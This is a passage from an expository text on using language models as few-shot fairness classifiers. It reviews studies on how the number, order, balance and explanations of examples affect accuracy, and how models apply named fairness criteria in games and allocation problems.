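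Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, removed this kind of help almost completely. They gave models rows from data tables in finance, biology, healthcare and other fields, without the column names, and asked them to predict the label of new rows. A model could not use what it knew about bank customers or patients because it only saw unnamed values. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional method that combines the votes of many small decision trees, on the same number of examples. Average accuracy was as follows:

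| Examples | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 57.0% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 60.2% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| 512 | 58.8% | 62.5% | 77.7% |

With eight examples, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5-mini scored nearly the same as the random forest. With 64 times as many, o3-mini gained less than 2 points, GPT-5-mini less than 5, and the random forest almost 19. Kwon and colleagues found a similar tie between their language model and their small network at ten examples. In both experiments, the language models were no better than a conventional method at learning from a handful of plain numerical examples.

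Prompted models can gain more from extra examples than these flat results suggest. Dong and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on about three million artificial prediction tasks, which did not include the test tasks. Over the same range, the original model went from 51.8% to 60.1%, while the trained version went from 58.4% to 75.3%, close to the random forest. Models larger or newer than o3-mini and GPT-5-mini may also use long prompts better, so the table is a reason to be cautious about relying on extra examples, but not a forecast for current systems.

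For a fairness classifier, I expect results between those of these two studies, depending on how familiar the user's criterion is. If she holds a common view of what people deserve, a few examples may be enough for the model to identify it. If her criterion is unusual, such as a 43% threshold that applies only to odd dollar amounts, the model has to work it out from the numbers, and judging by the table, hundreds of labels might not be enough.

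Extra examples can reduce accuracy. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, tested a model with 6.7 billion weights on MPQA, a set of short phrases that express opinions. Accuracy was 71.5% with 8 examples of each class, 83.1% with 16, and 79.8% with 32. On a dataset with five grades of sentiment, one model got steadily worse as the number of examples rose from one to eight per class, while GPT-3 got steadily better. GPT-3 did best with two examples per class on some datasets and with 32 on another.

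Zhao and colleagues suspect that each new example adds information but also makes the prompt longer and less like the text the model learned from. They try several numbers of examples and keep whichever gives the best accuracy on a few extra labelled cases. This improved accuracy by 4.6% in relative terms across ten datasets and ten models. The method is sensible for a company with plenty of labels, but less so for a user with only ten.

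### Order and balance

The midpoint learner gives the same answer whatever order her examples come in, but a language model may not. Ten examples can be arranged in a prompt in more than 3.6 million orders, and *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which the order affected accuracy when the prompt had few examples. One cause is recency bias, a tendency to give more weight to whatever comes last in the prompt. If the last three of ten examples were all labelled unfair, the model might be more likely to label the next case unfair, regardless of the offer.

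According to research that Golchin and colleagues cite, the order of examples has a negligible effect once a prompt holds a very large number of them. The choice of examples also matters less in such prompts. In their own tests with Google's Gemini models, picking the examples most similar to each new case often beat picking at random, but the advantage tended to shrink as prompts grew towards 200 examples. A fairness classifier with ten examples is therefore more sensitive to their order and selection than one with many more.

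Dong and colleagues reduce the problem by putting the examples into five different orders, sending the model all five prompts, and adding up the probabilities it assigns to each label. They then choose the label with the highest total. This takes five queries instead of one but needs no new labels, so it suits a user who has few. It requires access to the model's probabilities, though a majority vote over the five answers would be a reasonable substitute.

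Label balance is a separate problem. Dong and colleagues note that language models often follow surface features of a prompt, including how common each label is. If eight of ten examples are fair, a model may label too many offers fair just because that label is more common. Under the 30% rule, a random set of ten should contain three unfair offers on average, but about one set in seven contains one or none.

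Zhao and colleagues avoid this by including the same number of examples from each class. Balancing would barely change the midpoint learner's expected error under the 30% rule, which is about 4.6% with five random unfair examples and five random fair ones, and 4.5% with ten unselected examples. The reason to balance a prompt is therefore that the model tends to copy label frequencies, since balanced examples contain no more information about the threshold. Balancing could also make the model flag too many offers as unfair, because unfair offers are a minority in most real games and the model may copy the half-and-half ratio in its prompt.

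Kwon and colleagues tested whether the balance of labels matters in their longer bargaining task, where the language model judged whether a negotiator was stubborn. They replaced the three examples in the prompt with new ones that had mixed labels, only positive labels or only negative labels. Labelling accuracy averaged 93% across these variations, compared with 97% for the original prompt. The loss was small even though some prompts had only one kind of label, but every example came with a written explanation, so the model had more information than the labels alone.

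## What an explanation adds to an example

Kwon and colleagues removed the explanations to measure how much they contributed. In the Ultimatum Game, the language model had labelled outcomes with high accuracy when given one explained example. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of agents trained on its labels fell by 28.8 points. The two falls are similar because an agent learns from all the labels it receives, including the incorrect ones.

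The labelling figure corresponds to 190 of 600 verdicts, and 600 is the total for four criteria, 50 test splits and three seeds. The figure therefore probably excludes the exactly-50% rule, on which every system scored 100%.

If the model scored around 90% with the explained example, in line with its overall average in this game, then it scored about 60% with the example alone. That is far below the 85% to 87% that the midpoint learner from the previous section averages after one random example, and not much better than always repeating the verdict in the prompt.

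This result weakens one reason for using language models, the hope that commonsense expectations learned from the training text would make up for a lack of examples. The average includes the dollar rules, where such expectations help less, but a score near 60% suggests that text-davinci-002 made little use of them when it had only an example without an explanation.

### What the published explanation gives away

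In the published single-example prompt, the explanation of the $0.22 offer is "P2 receives $0.22 < $3 so P2 should reject this offer." This sentence contains the relevant amount, the direction of the comparison and the exact cut-off of $3, which is 30% of $10. To judge the next offer, the model only has to replace $0.22 with $0.79.

Kwon and colleagues write that their prompts do not explicitly mention the user's criterion. This is accurate for the ten-example prompt, which contains only splits and labels. It holds for the explained prompt only in a narrow sense, because that prompt omits the rule "reject offers below 30%" but includes the number needed to classify every possible division of $10. High accuracy with the explained prompt shows that the model can apply a cut-off it has been given, which is much easier than inferring one from a user's choices.

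Giving the cut-off also changes who could use the method, which was meant for people who can't name their percentage. Anyone who can write "$0.22 < $3" already knows their cut-off and could state it as a rule, without an example. Someone who doesn't know it would more likely write that 22 cents is an insult. The model could learn from that explanation that low offers are the problem, but not which offers count as low, and the published example doesn't show how accurate the model would be with such an explanation.

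Taken literally, the explanation fits a $3 minimum as well as a 30% threshold. Labels can distinguish these two rules only if they cover splits of other sums, but one phrase in an explanation is enough, such as "$0.22 is about 2% of the money, which is less than 30%."

### How many labels a sentence can replace

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a split has probability *p* of being unfair, its label carries on average

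*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The expected information from a label is 1 bit when *p* is one half and less for any other value. Suppose a learner thinks every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An offer of $0.22 out of $10 is then unfair with probability 97.8%, so she can expect only 0.15 bits from the label. The label is "unfair", as she expected, and gives her −log₂ 0.978, or about 0.03 bits.

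A cut-off stated to the nearest percentage point picks one value out of about a hundred, which is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information. Finding the cut-off that precisely from labelled examples takes seven labels, even if a program chooses each offer to halve the remaining range. With random offers, it takes about 100 labels to bring the expected error down to half a percentage point.

A test with only 50 splits can't detect such small errors. But a learner still needs about 25 randomly chosen labelled splits to average just one wrong verdict in 50. In the Ultimatum Game test, a sentence that names the cut-off is therefore more useful than 25 labelled examples, so it isn't surprising that one explained example could match ten plain ones.

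An explanation that names the relevant feature can reduce the number of labels even further. The user in the previous section, whose threshold might depend on ten facts about the players, would need over 10,000 labels. Suppose she explains one verdict by writing that the Responder did most of the work. If the model takes this to mean that the other nine facts don't matter, only two situations remain, and about 20 labels are enough to find both thresholds.

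An explanation gives one reason for one verdict, and the user may have other reasons that didn't apply to that case. A learner that treats every explanation as the complete criterion will learn quickly but sometimes learn the wrong one. Labels are less informative, but they don't cause this error.

### Information or reasoning

Unlike the plain prompt, the explained prompt also included the phrase "Let's think step by step", both before the explanation and at the end of the new case. The model therefore wrote out its own comparison before reaching a verdict. Its higher accuracy could come from the information in the explanation, from working through the new case in writing, or from both.

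An experiment could separate the two by keeping the example fixed and changing one thing at a time:

| The example contains | The model answers immediately | The model reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | Neither benefit | Reasoning only |
| Label and explanation | Information only | Both |

Kwon and colleagues compare an explained example with an unexplained one, but they don't report all four combinations of example and explanation. Two more prompts would be useful. One would give an explanation that leaves out the $3 cut-off, such as "the Responder receives only $0.22, so she should reject". The other would state the cut-off and give no example. If the cut-off alone worked as well as the explained example, the example would have added nothing.

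In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested three of these four combinations on other tasks. One of their models was text-davinci-002, which Kwon and colleagues also used. In one task, the models answered questions about invented facts, such as who spends time with a student. In another, they had to combine information from two paragraphs while ignoring misleading ones. In the third, they had to classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Each test had 250 questions, and the prompts contained between 6 and 32 examples.

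| Task | Labels only | Answer, then explanation | Explanation, then answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts | 72.0% | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| Two paragraphs | 77.7% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 69.1% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

When the model answers before it explains, its own explanation can't affect the answer, so any change from the labels-only score must come from the explanations in the prompt. Those explanations added 9 points on the invented facts and almost nothing on the other two tasks. Letting the model explain before it answered added another 5 to 6 points on all three. These differences are rough, because the standard deviation of scores across choices of examples was as high as 7.6 points.

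In the Ultimatum Game, the information in an explanation probably matters more than the reasoning. Comparing an amount, such as $0.79, with the $3 in the published prompt is enough to decide every new case, and it takes little reasoning. An explanation of why Mary is the answer to one question, by contrast, contains no facts about the names in the next question.

Ye and Durrett tested three other large models of the time, and explanations helped them much less. When the models explained before answering, their results ranged from 5 points better to 15 points worse than with labels alone. Only text-davinci-002 improved on every task, and Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from it because OpenAI had not described how it differed from its predecessor. Kwon and colleagues might have found a much smaller benefit with another model from 2022.

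The explanations that models write for new cases can also be false. On the invented facts, text-davinci-002's explanations agreed with the input 91.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor, InstructGPT. False explanations tended to come with wrong answers, and Ye and Durrett used this pattern to improve InstructGPT's accuracy.

The designer of a fairness classifier could do something similar. If the model writes that the Responder receives $9.21 when the offer was $0.79, a short program can detect the mismatch and discard the verdict. The program can't detect that the model applied a cut-off the user never wanted, unless the user has stated a cut-off.

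Asking a model to reason without showing it examples of reasoning can make it less accurate. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM on multiple-choice questions about whether the narrator did something clearly wrong in each of two short scenarios. Accuracy was 57.1% with no examples, and asking the model to think step by step lowered it to 53.2%. Five examples raised it to 68.0%, and five examples with reasoning written by the researchers raised it to 75.3%. The written reasoning seems to have helped by showing the model which considerations count, although it also showed the model how to lay out an answer.

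### Changing the explanation

Kwon and colleagues tested how much the wording of explanations matters in their longer bargaining task, where two negotiators called Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls. The language model had to judge whether Alice was stubborn, using three explained examples. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time:

| Prompt | Labelling accuracy |
| --- | --- |
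| Original | 97% |
| Other example negotiations | 93% |
| Synonyms for "stubborn" | 91% |
| Other explanations, or none | 79% |
| Supervised baseline, same three examples | 58% |

The 79% is an average over three prompts. Two had alternative explanations that the researchers thought a user might plausibly give, one set better than the other, and the third had no explanations. Changing the explanations lowered accuracy even when the prompt still included some. If both prompts with alternative explanations had matched the original 97%, the prompt without explanations would have scored only 43%, but Kwon and colleagues report that every variation beat the baseline's 58%. The two prompts with alternative explanations must therefore have averaged below 90%.

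The original explanations had an unusual advantage, because one of them nearly repeats the definition that Kwon and colleagues used to mark the verdicts. It describes Alice as stubborn because she "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", and the definition was that Alice repeatedly suggests the same proposal. Although Kwon and colleagues write that they gave the model only examples and no definitions, this explanation gave it one, much as the $3 gave it the cut-off in the Ultimatum Game.

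A user might instead explain that Alice was stubborn because she refused to give up the hats. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it differs from the researchers' definition, so a model that followed the explanation would do what the user wanted and still score lower. Some of the 18-point loss may reflect disagreement about what "stubborn" means rather than a failure to follow the prompt.

The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points for the changed explanations. Still, changing the explanations reduced accuracy the most, so someone with limited time to write a prompt should probably focus on the explanations.

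### Explanations with newer models

Models have improved a great deal since text-davinci-002 and may need less help from explanations. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts containing five plain examples with prompts containing five examples that each included one to three sentences of reasoning. It tested four models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

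The tasks were general moral judgements, not verdicts on how people divided money. In ETHICS, a dataset of short dilemmas, the model decides whether an action is acceptable. In one example, a person drops some tomatoes in a shop and puts them back on the shelf, and the explanation is that this is dishonest and puts other people's health at risk. Scruples contains longer personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model chooses one of five verdicts, including that the author is at fault, that the other person is, or that nobody is.

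| Model | Short dilemmas: plain | Short dilemmas: explained | Longer stories: plain | Longer stories: explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.9% | 91.1% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 91.5% | 47.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.9% | 92.4% | 58.7% | 53.0% |

On the short dilemmas, explanations changed accuracy by less than a point for three models and lowered it by almost 3 points for Claude. On the longer stories, they raised accuracy by 12.7 points for Gemini, 8.5 for Claude and about 3 for GPT-4.1, but lowered it by almost 6 for DeepSeek.

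Thomas and colleagues ran each prompt once per case and used only about half to three fifths as many cases for the explained prompts. A rough calculation, treating the two sets of cases as independent samples, suggests that chance could explain all four differences on the short dilemmas and GPT-4.1's gain on the stories. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's and Gemini's larger gains on the stories, or DeepSeek's loss on them.

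The simplest reason for the contrast between the datasets is that explanations had little room to improve results on the short dilemmas, where all four models already scored above 90% with plain examples. The stories are harder, and their labels come from the judgements of one online community. A model may have good moral opinions and still need to be shown how that community assigns blame. If this is right, explanations would help more when a user's fairness criterion is personal or unusual, as in the stories, than when most people share it, as in the short dilemmas.

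None of these explanations reveals the answer to later cases the way the $3 did. In one of the Scruples examples, the author asks her boyfriend to skip a beach trip unless she can come too, and the explanation is that this is controlling. That reason might apply to another story about a jealous partner, but it doesn't apply to another of the examples, a quarrel about ink and a broken pen. This may be why the gains were so uneven and much smaller than the 32 points in the Ultimatum Game.

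Asking for reasoning without showing any did little good here too. Thomas and colleagues also tested prompts without examples, with and without a request to think step by step. The request lowered accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, mostly by small amounts. On the longer stories, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 3 points, while adding explanations to the examples raised it by almost 13. Gemini's improvement therefore more likely came from the content of the examples and their explanations than from the request to reason.

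Explanations didn't remove the need for varied examples. When Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 explained examples of only acceptable actions, or only unacceptable ones, its accuracy on the short dilemmas fell by 1.1 and 1.5 points respectively. Without explanations, the same change lowered accuracy by about 1 point. These losses are small, and they didn't come from the model copying the label in its examples. After unexplained examples of only unacceptable actions, for instance, it identified almost exactly the same share of unacceptable actions as before.

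More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Ma and colleagues also designed a longer procedure in which the model generates questions about how the situation might have been different, answers them, summarises its reasoning several times and picks the best summary before giving a verdict. When Flan-PaLM was given no examples, this raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 66.2%. Thomas and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on the newer models, using 50 to 100 cases for each, and accuracy fell for all four models on both datasets. On the longer stories, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 27.4%, and it used about 30 times as much text per case.

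## Fairness criteria given by name, without examples

If a user's criterion has a well-known name, its name might replace both the examples and the explanations. Kwon and colleagues tested this by asking text-davinci-002, without labelled examples, which outcomes met a criterion such as "Pareto-optimal". They used matrix games, in which two players each choose between two actions at the same time. Their choices lead to one of four outcomes, each with a payoff for both players.

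They tested four criteria:

- Total welfare: no other outcome has a larger sum of payoffs.
- Equality: both players get the same payoff.
- Rawlsian fairness: no other outcome has a higher smallest payoff. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.
- Pareto-optimality: no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

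Total welfare and Pareto-optimality measure efficiency more than fairness. Every way of dividing $10 has the same total, and neither player can get more unless the other gets less, so even a split that gives the Responder nothing meets both criteria.

### Working through a game of Chicken

In Chicken, each player can give way or hold firm. Holding firm pays best if the other player gives way, but both players get nothing if neither does. With the payoffs that Kwon and colleagues used, the four outcomes compare as follows:

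| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Equal? | Smallest payoff | Pareto-optimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both give way | (2, 2) | 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Only Player 1 gives way | (1, 3) | 4 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Only Player 2 gives way | (3, 1) | 4 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Neither gives way | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes | 0 | No |

The outcomes (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 1) share the highest total, so all three meet the total welfare criterion. They are also Pareto-optimal. Moving from (1, 3) to (2, 2), for example, helps Player 1 but takes a point from Player 2. The (0, 0) outcome is not Pareto-optimal because both players do better in every other outcome. Only (2, 2) is fair in the Rawlsian sense, while (2, 2) and (0, 0) both meet the equality criterion.

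Equality, as defined, counts (0, 0) as fair, which may seem odd. A rejected offer in the Ultimatum Game also leaves both players with nothing, so a classifier that applied equality to the final payoffs would label every rejection fair. The exactly-50% rule avoids this because it applies to the offer.

Equality is also the only one of the four criteria that a classifier can check from a single outcome. For the other three, it has to know the alternatives. In Chicken, (1, 3) fails the Rawlsian test because (2, 2) is available, but it would pass if the only alternative were (0, 0). A prompt that names one of those three criteria therefore has to list the possible outcomes as well as the one to judge.

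### The prompt and the test games

Kwon and colleagues listed all four outcomes as options A to D, with their payoffs, and asked which option or options met a named criterion. They added "Let's think step by step" and the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is". The model had to complete the definition, reason about the options and give its answer. For comparison, they ran a prompt that named no criterion and asked which options the players should select.

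The model had no example format to copy, so its replies varied and the researchers had to interpret them by hand instead of with a parser.

Besides Chicken, the researchers used three other well-known games. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In Stag Hunt, both do best by cooperating, but each can choose a safer and smaller reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, yet both would be better off if neither did. With the usual payoffs for these three games, the number of correct outcomes out of four is:

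| Game | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Kwon and colleagues adjusted the wording of their prompt on Battle of the Sexes until it gave accurate results, then kept the same structure for every game. Battle of the Sexes was also one of the test games, so a quarter of the test used the game on which they had tuned the prompt. In this game, total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality all have the same correct answer, the two outcomes in which the players meet. This makes it a poor game for tuning, because a model that confused the three criteria would still look accurate.

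### What an accuracy of 61% means

Naming the criterion raised average labelling accuracy from 19% to 61%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 91% from the Ultimatum Game because the scoring was much stricter, with any answer that included a wrong outcome scoring zero. In Chicken, for example, a model that listed (2, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 3) as equal would score zero, although it had judged three of the four outcomes correctly.

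An answer with no wrong outcomes seems to have earned partial credit for each correct one it included. To convert the scores into a more familiar measure, suppose a model judges each outcome correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *c* of the four outcomes are correct. It avoids all the wrong outcomes with probability *p*⁴⁻ᶜ, and includes a share *p* of the correct ones on average. Its expected score is therefore

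*p*⁴⁻ᶜ × *p* = *p*⁵⁻ᶜ

For random guessing, *p* = 0.5, and the formula averaged over the four games gives 12.5% for total welfare and equality, 7.8% for Rawlsian fairness and 17.2% for Pareto-optimality. These match the paper's random-guess scores exactly, which supports this reading of the scoring rule.

On the same assumptions, a score of 61% corresponds to judging about 85% of individual outcomes correctly, and 19% corresponds to about 58%. So the model applied named criteria better than the 61% score suggests, but it was still far from reliable on problems that take a person a minute. The conversion is rough because mistakes tend to occur together. A model that misunderstands the criterion may get every part of the answer wrong.

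Kwon and colleagues report that when no criterion was named, the model often invented payoffs and reasoned incoherently, much like a random guesser. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it applied a different standard of fairness.

### Familiar games in an unfamiliar order

The researchers also shuffled the payoffs among the pairs of actions. In the shuffled version of Chicken, the (2, 2) payoff moved from option A to option B, and (3, 1) took its place. The four pairs of payoffs remained the same, so a model that based its answer on them would only have to change the letters.

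Shuffling lowered accuracy for most criteria. Naming the criterion improved accuracy by 48 percentage points in the usual order, but only 36 points in the shuffled order. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the model had seen these games in its training text, where each pair of actions usually has particular payoffs. They never named the game in the prompt, but the model could have recognised it from the arrangement of the numbers.

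The experiment was too small to be sure of this. Four games and four criteria make only 16 combinations for each order, so a 12-point difference is about two complete answers.

### Knowing a definition and applying it

The model correctly completed the definitions of total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality, but its definition of Rawlsian fairness was only partly right. It called this the "maxmin value of the game" and described the minimum that a player could get while the other player maximises their own reward.

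The model seems to have mixed up two ideas with similar names. Rawlsian fairness, also called maximin, depends on how well the worse-off player does. In game theory, a player's maximin value is the highest payoff she can guarantee herself, whatever the other player does.

The confusion doesn't always change the answer. In Chicken, giving way guarantees a payoff of 1 and holding firm guarantees only 0, so two players who wanted the best guarantee would both give way and reach (2, 2), which is also the Rawlsian outcome. The answers differ in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Betrayal guarantees 1 and cooperation guarantees only 0, so the same two players would reach (1, 1), but the Rawlsian outcome is (3, 3). A designer who checked the model's verdicts only on Chicken would miss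 the mistake.

The model also made errors after defining a criterion correctly. Kwon and colleagues attribute these to its uneven ability to work out whether an outcome fits the definition it has just given.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including Pareto-optimality. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It also failed 40% of the time on each of two other tasks, creating an example under set conditions and editing one. To create an example for Pareto-optimality, a model had to construct a game with nine outcomes,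 a specified number of them Pareto-optimal.

These averages cover concepts ranging from haikus to the sunk cost fallacy, so they don't give an error rate for fairness criteria. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but support this with selected examples instead of human scores on the same questions.

Asking a model to check its own work may not catch these errors, because a model can apply the wrong version of a concept quite consistently. In a separate test where models created examples and later judged them, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples in the main test.

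### Choosing a fair division and devising one

The matrix games came with a short list of outcomes, but Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, mostly asked models to devise an outcome. They used ten problems from a 2007 study by the economists Herreiner and Puppe. In each problem, several people place their own values on a set of indivisible goods, and the model could give each good to one person or throw it away. Equality here means that each person receives goods worth the same amount by their own valuation.

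The difference between choosing a fair allocation and devising one is clearest in a problem with three people and four goods. Each good can go to any of the three people or to nobody, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible allocations. Apart from the one that gives nobody anything, only one allocation gives all three people the same value, 45 each. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest allocation, GPT-4o produced the 45-each allocation once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did. When they offered a menu of four allocations, GPT-4o and Claude each picked the equal one more than 80% of the time.

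The menu listed who would get which goods but not what each bundle was worth, so GPT-4o and Claude probably calculated the values and detected that they were equal. Checking that an allocation is equal takes a few additions, while finding one may require searching through hundreds of possibilities.

The equal allocation wasn't an obvious choice, either. Another option gave the three people (48, 60, 52), which is better for all of them. Its smallest payoff, 48, is also larger than the smallest payoff of any other allocation in this problem, so a Rawlsian would prefer it.

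Hosseini and Khanna also tried stating the criterion, so that the models didn't need to know its definition already. For equality, they asked for the allocation in which everyone has exactly the same value for their bundle. In a problem with six goods and three people, GPT-4o found this allocation in only 3% of its answers, and the other three models never found it. Yet GPT-4o and Claude chose it from a menu more than 80% of the time, even though the question didn't mention equality.

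Their smallest problem has only two people and three goods. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Besides total welfare, equality and Rawlsian fairness, the researchers tested envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The table gives the share of answers that met the stated criterion:

| Criterion | Payoffs that meet it | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
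| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare | (80, 40) | 88% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Rawlsian fairness | (45, 65) | 71% | 87% | 40% | 31% |
| Envy-freeness | (45, 40), for example | 52% | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Equality | (35, 35) | 16% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

Total welfare is easy to maximise because the model can assign each good separately to whoever values it most. Rawlsian fairness requires comparing whole allocations. Equality and envy-freeness are harder still, because both require discarding a good that someone wants. To reach (35, 35), the model has to discard the good that Person 2 values at 40. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a tendency to allocate every good, although the instructions explicitly allowed discarding. The size of the search is a weaker explanation here than in the larger problems, because there are only 27 possible allocations.

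In one answer to another problem, GPT-4o named the right criterion, "Max-Min Fair Allocation" (another name for the Rawlsian criterion), but applied it incorrectly. It gave each person one good, which left them with 47, 48 and 20. The last good was then supposed to go to the person with the lowest total, but GPT-4o gave it to the person with 47. Even without this mistake, the result would have been (47, 48, 43), while the highest possible minimum was 45, because the procedure it chose doesn't guarantee a Rawlsian allocation.

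### Telling a model what to care about

Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models personas, telling a model that it cared about a criterion instead of instructing it to satisfy it. On average this made little difference. For equality, GPT-4o succeeded about 17% of the time with either wording, averaged over four problems. But the effect varied widely between individual problems. In the smallest problem, Gemini found an envy-free allocation in 7% of answers when instructed to and in 50% when told that it cared about envy-freeness. In a problem that included some money to divide, Claude satisfied the Rawlsian criterion in 77% of answers when instructed to, but in only 8% with the persona.

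The models were also sensitive to order. In one problem, Claude gave the same allocation in 77% of its answers, but that share fell by 73 percentage points when the researchers reordered the three people. These problems are far less famous than Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so recognizing a familiar game probably doesn't explain the change. Sensitivity to order might also explain part of the drop that Kwon and colleagues found when they shuffled the payoffs.

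Hosseini and Khanna asked models to pick the fairest of five unequal allocations of the goods in one problem, with gaps between the best-off and worst-off person that ranged from 20 to 72. GPT-4o picked the smallest gap in 89% of its answers and Claude in 73%, while Gemini picked the largest gap in 93% and Llama in 73%. The question didn't name a fairness criterion, so Gemini and Llama may have failed to compare the payoffs, or they may have been choosing by total welfare, since the most unequal option also had the highest total. Asking which option was the most equal would have separated the two explanations.

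### Models from 2026

No published experiment appears to have tested these named criteria on a model from 2026. The closest is *Fair Like Us?* by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), which included GPT-5.6-Terra. They built their cases from formal criteria such as envy-freeness, but in their main prompts they asked the model whether its own share was acceptable, or whether it wanted to swap with someone else. The model could use any standard, so its answers can't show whether it would apply a criterion a user named.

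Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with four pairs of small numbers, but they may still struggle with a criterion whose name has more than one meaning. "Equality" could refer to equal money, an equal number of goods or equal value to each recipient, and a model that assumes the wrong meaning can give the wrong verdict even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. The user can remove this risk by adding a one-sentence definition.

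When the payoffs are numbers, a few lines of code can apply all four criteria without error, so a language model isn't needed. A model would be more useful when outcomes are described in prose, such as letters from heirs about which heirlooms matter to them, because it would first have to work out what each person values. The matrix games and division problems didn't test this, since the researchers supplied every payoff or value as a number.

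## When people's judgements are the standard

With a 30% threshold, every split has one right answer. When the standard is what people think, two people may disagree about the same outcome, and a classifier has to contradict one of them. For example, just over half of the Kenyan farmers mentioned earlier accepted a 30% share. A classifier that predicted "accept" for all of them would be right just over half the time at that offer, and predicting "reject" would be less accurate.

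If a share *q* of people call an outcome fair, a classifier that gives one verdict per outcome can match the judgements of at most a share *q* or 1 − *q* of them, whichever is larger. Its highest possible accuracy is the average of this larger share over all test cases. This limit is close to 100% if nearly everybody agrees on every test case, and much lower if the test includes contested cases.

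### Everyday justice without the disputed cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, removed most of the disagreement in advance. They built ETHICS, the dataset from which Thomas and colleagues took their short dilemmas. Its justice section contains about 27,000 statements. Paid online workers wrote them in groups of four, with two reasonable and two unreasonable statements in each group.

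Some groups test impartiality, or whether a reason justifies treating someone differently from usual. In one, a parent who doesn't usually nag her son explains why she did today. Her explanation is reasonable if he skipped school to see a film, but not if he cooked chicken instead of beef. Other groups test desert, or what people deserve. Someone may deserve community service instead of jail because he only stole a candy bar, but not because he killed two people instead of twenty.

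Several workers relabelled each statement, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded statements with low agreement between workers. A justification counted as reasonable if the workers could easily imagine an ordinary person giving it in normal circumstances. This is a weaker test than whether the workers agreed with the justification, since you can see why a colleague thinks he deserves a promotion and still think he is wrong. A classifier trained on these labels learns which claims sound reasonable, which isn't quite the same as learning which outcomes are fair.

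The training set has 21,791 justice statements. A model judges each test statement separately but gets credit for a group of four only if all four judgements are right, so random guessing scores 0.5⁴, or about 6%. GPT-3 had a few labelled examples in its prompt, while Hendrycks and colleagues trained four much smaller language models on the full training set. For the hard test, they removed statements that a model could get right from superficial cues.

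| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| BERT-base, trained | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| BERT-large, trained | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained | 59.9% | 38.2% |

If a model's errors are independent, its accuracy on single statements is the fourth root of its score. ALBERT's 38.2% on the hard test would then mean that it classified about 79% of single statements correctly, and GPT-3's 11.9% would mean about 59%. By this estimate, GPT-3 was not much better than a coin toss in 2020, even on judgements that most people share. BERT-base fell nearly to the level of guessing on the hard test, so much of what it had learned from over 20,000 labels was probably superficial.

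### GPT-4 and the pool behind its 50 examples

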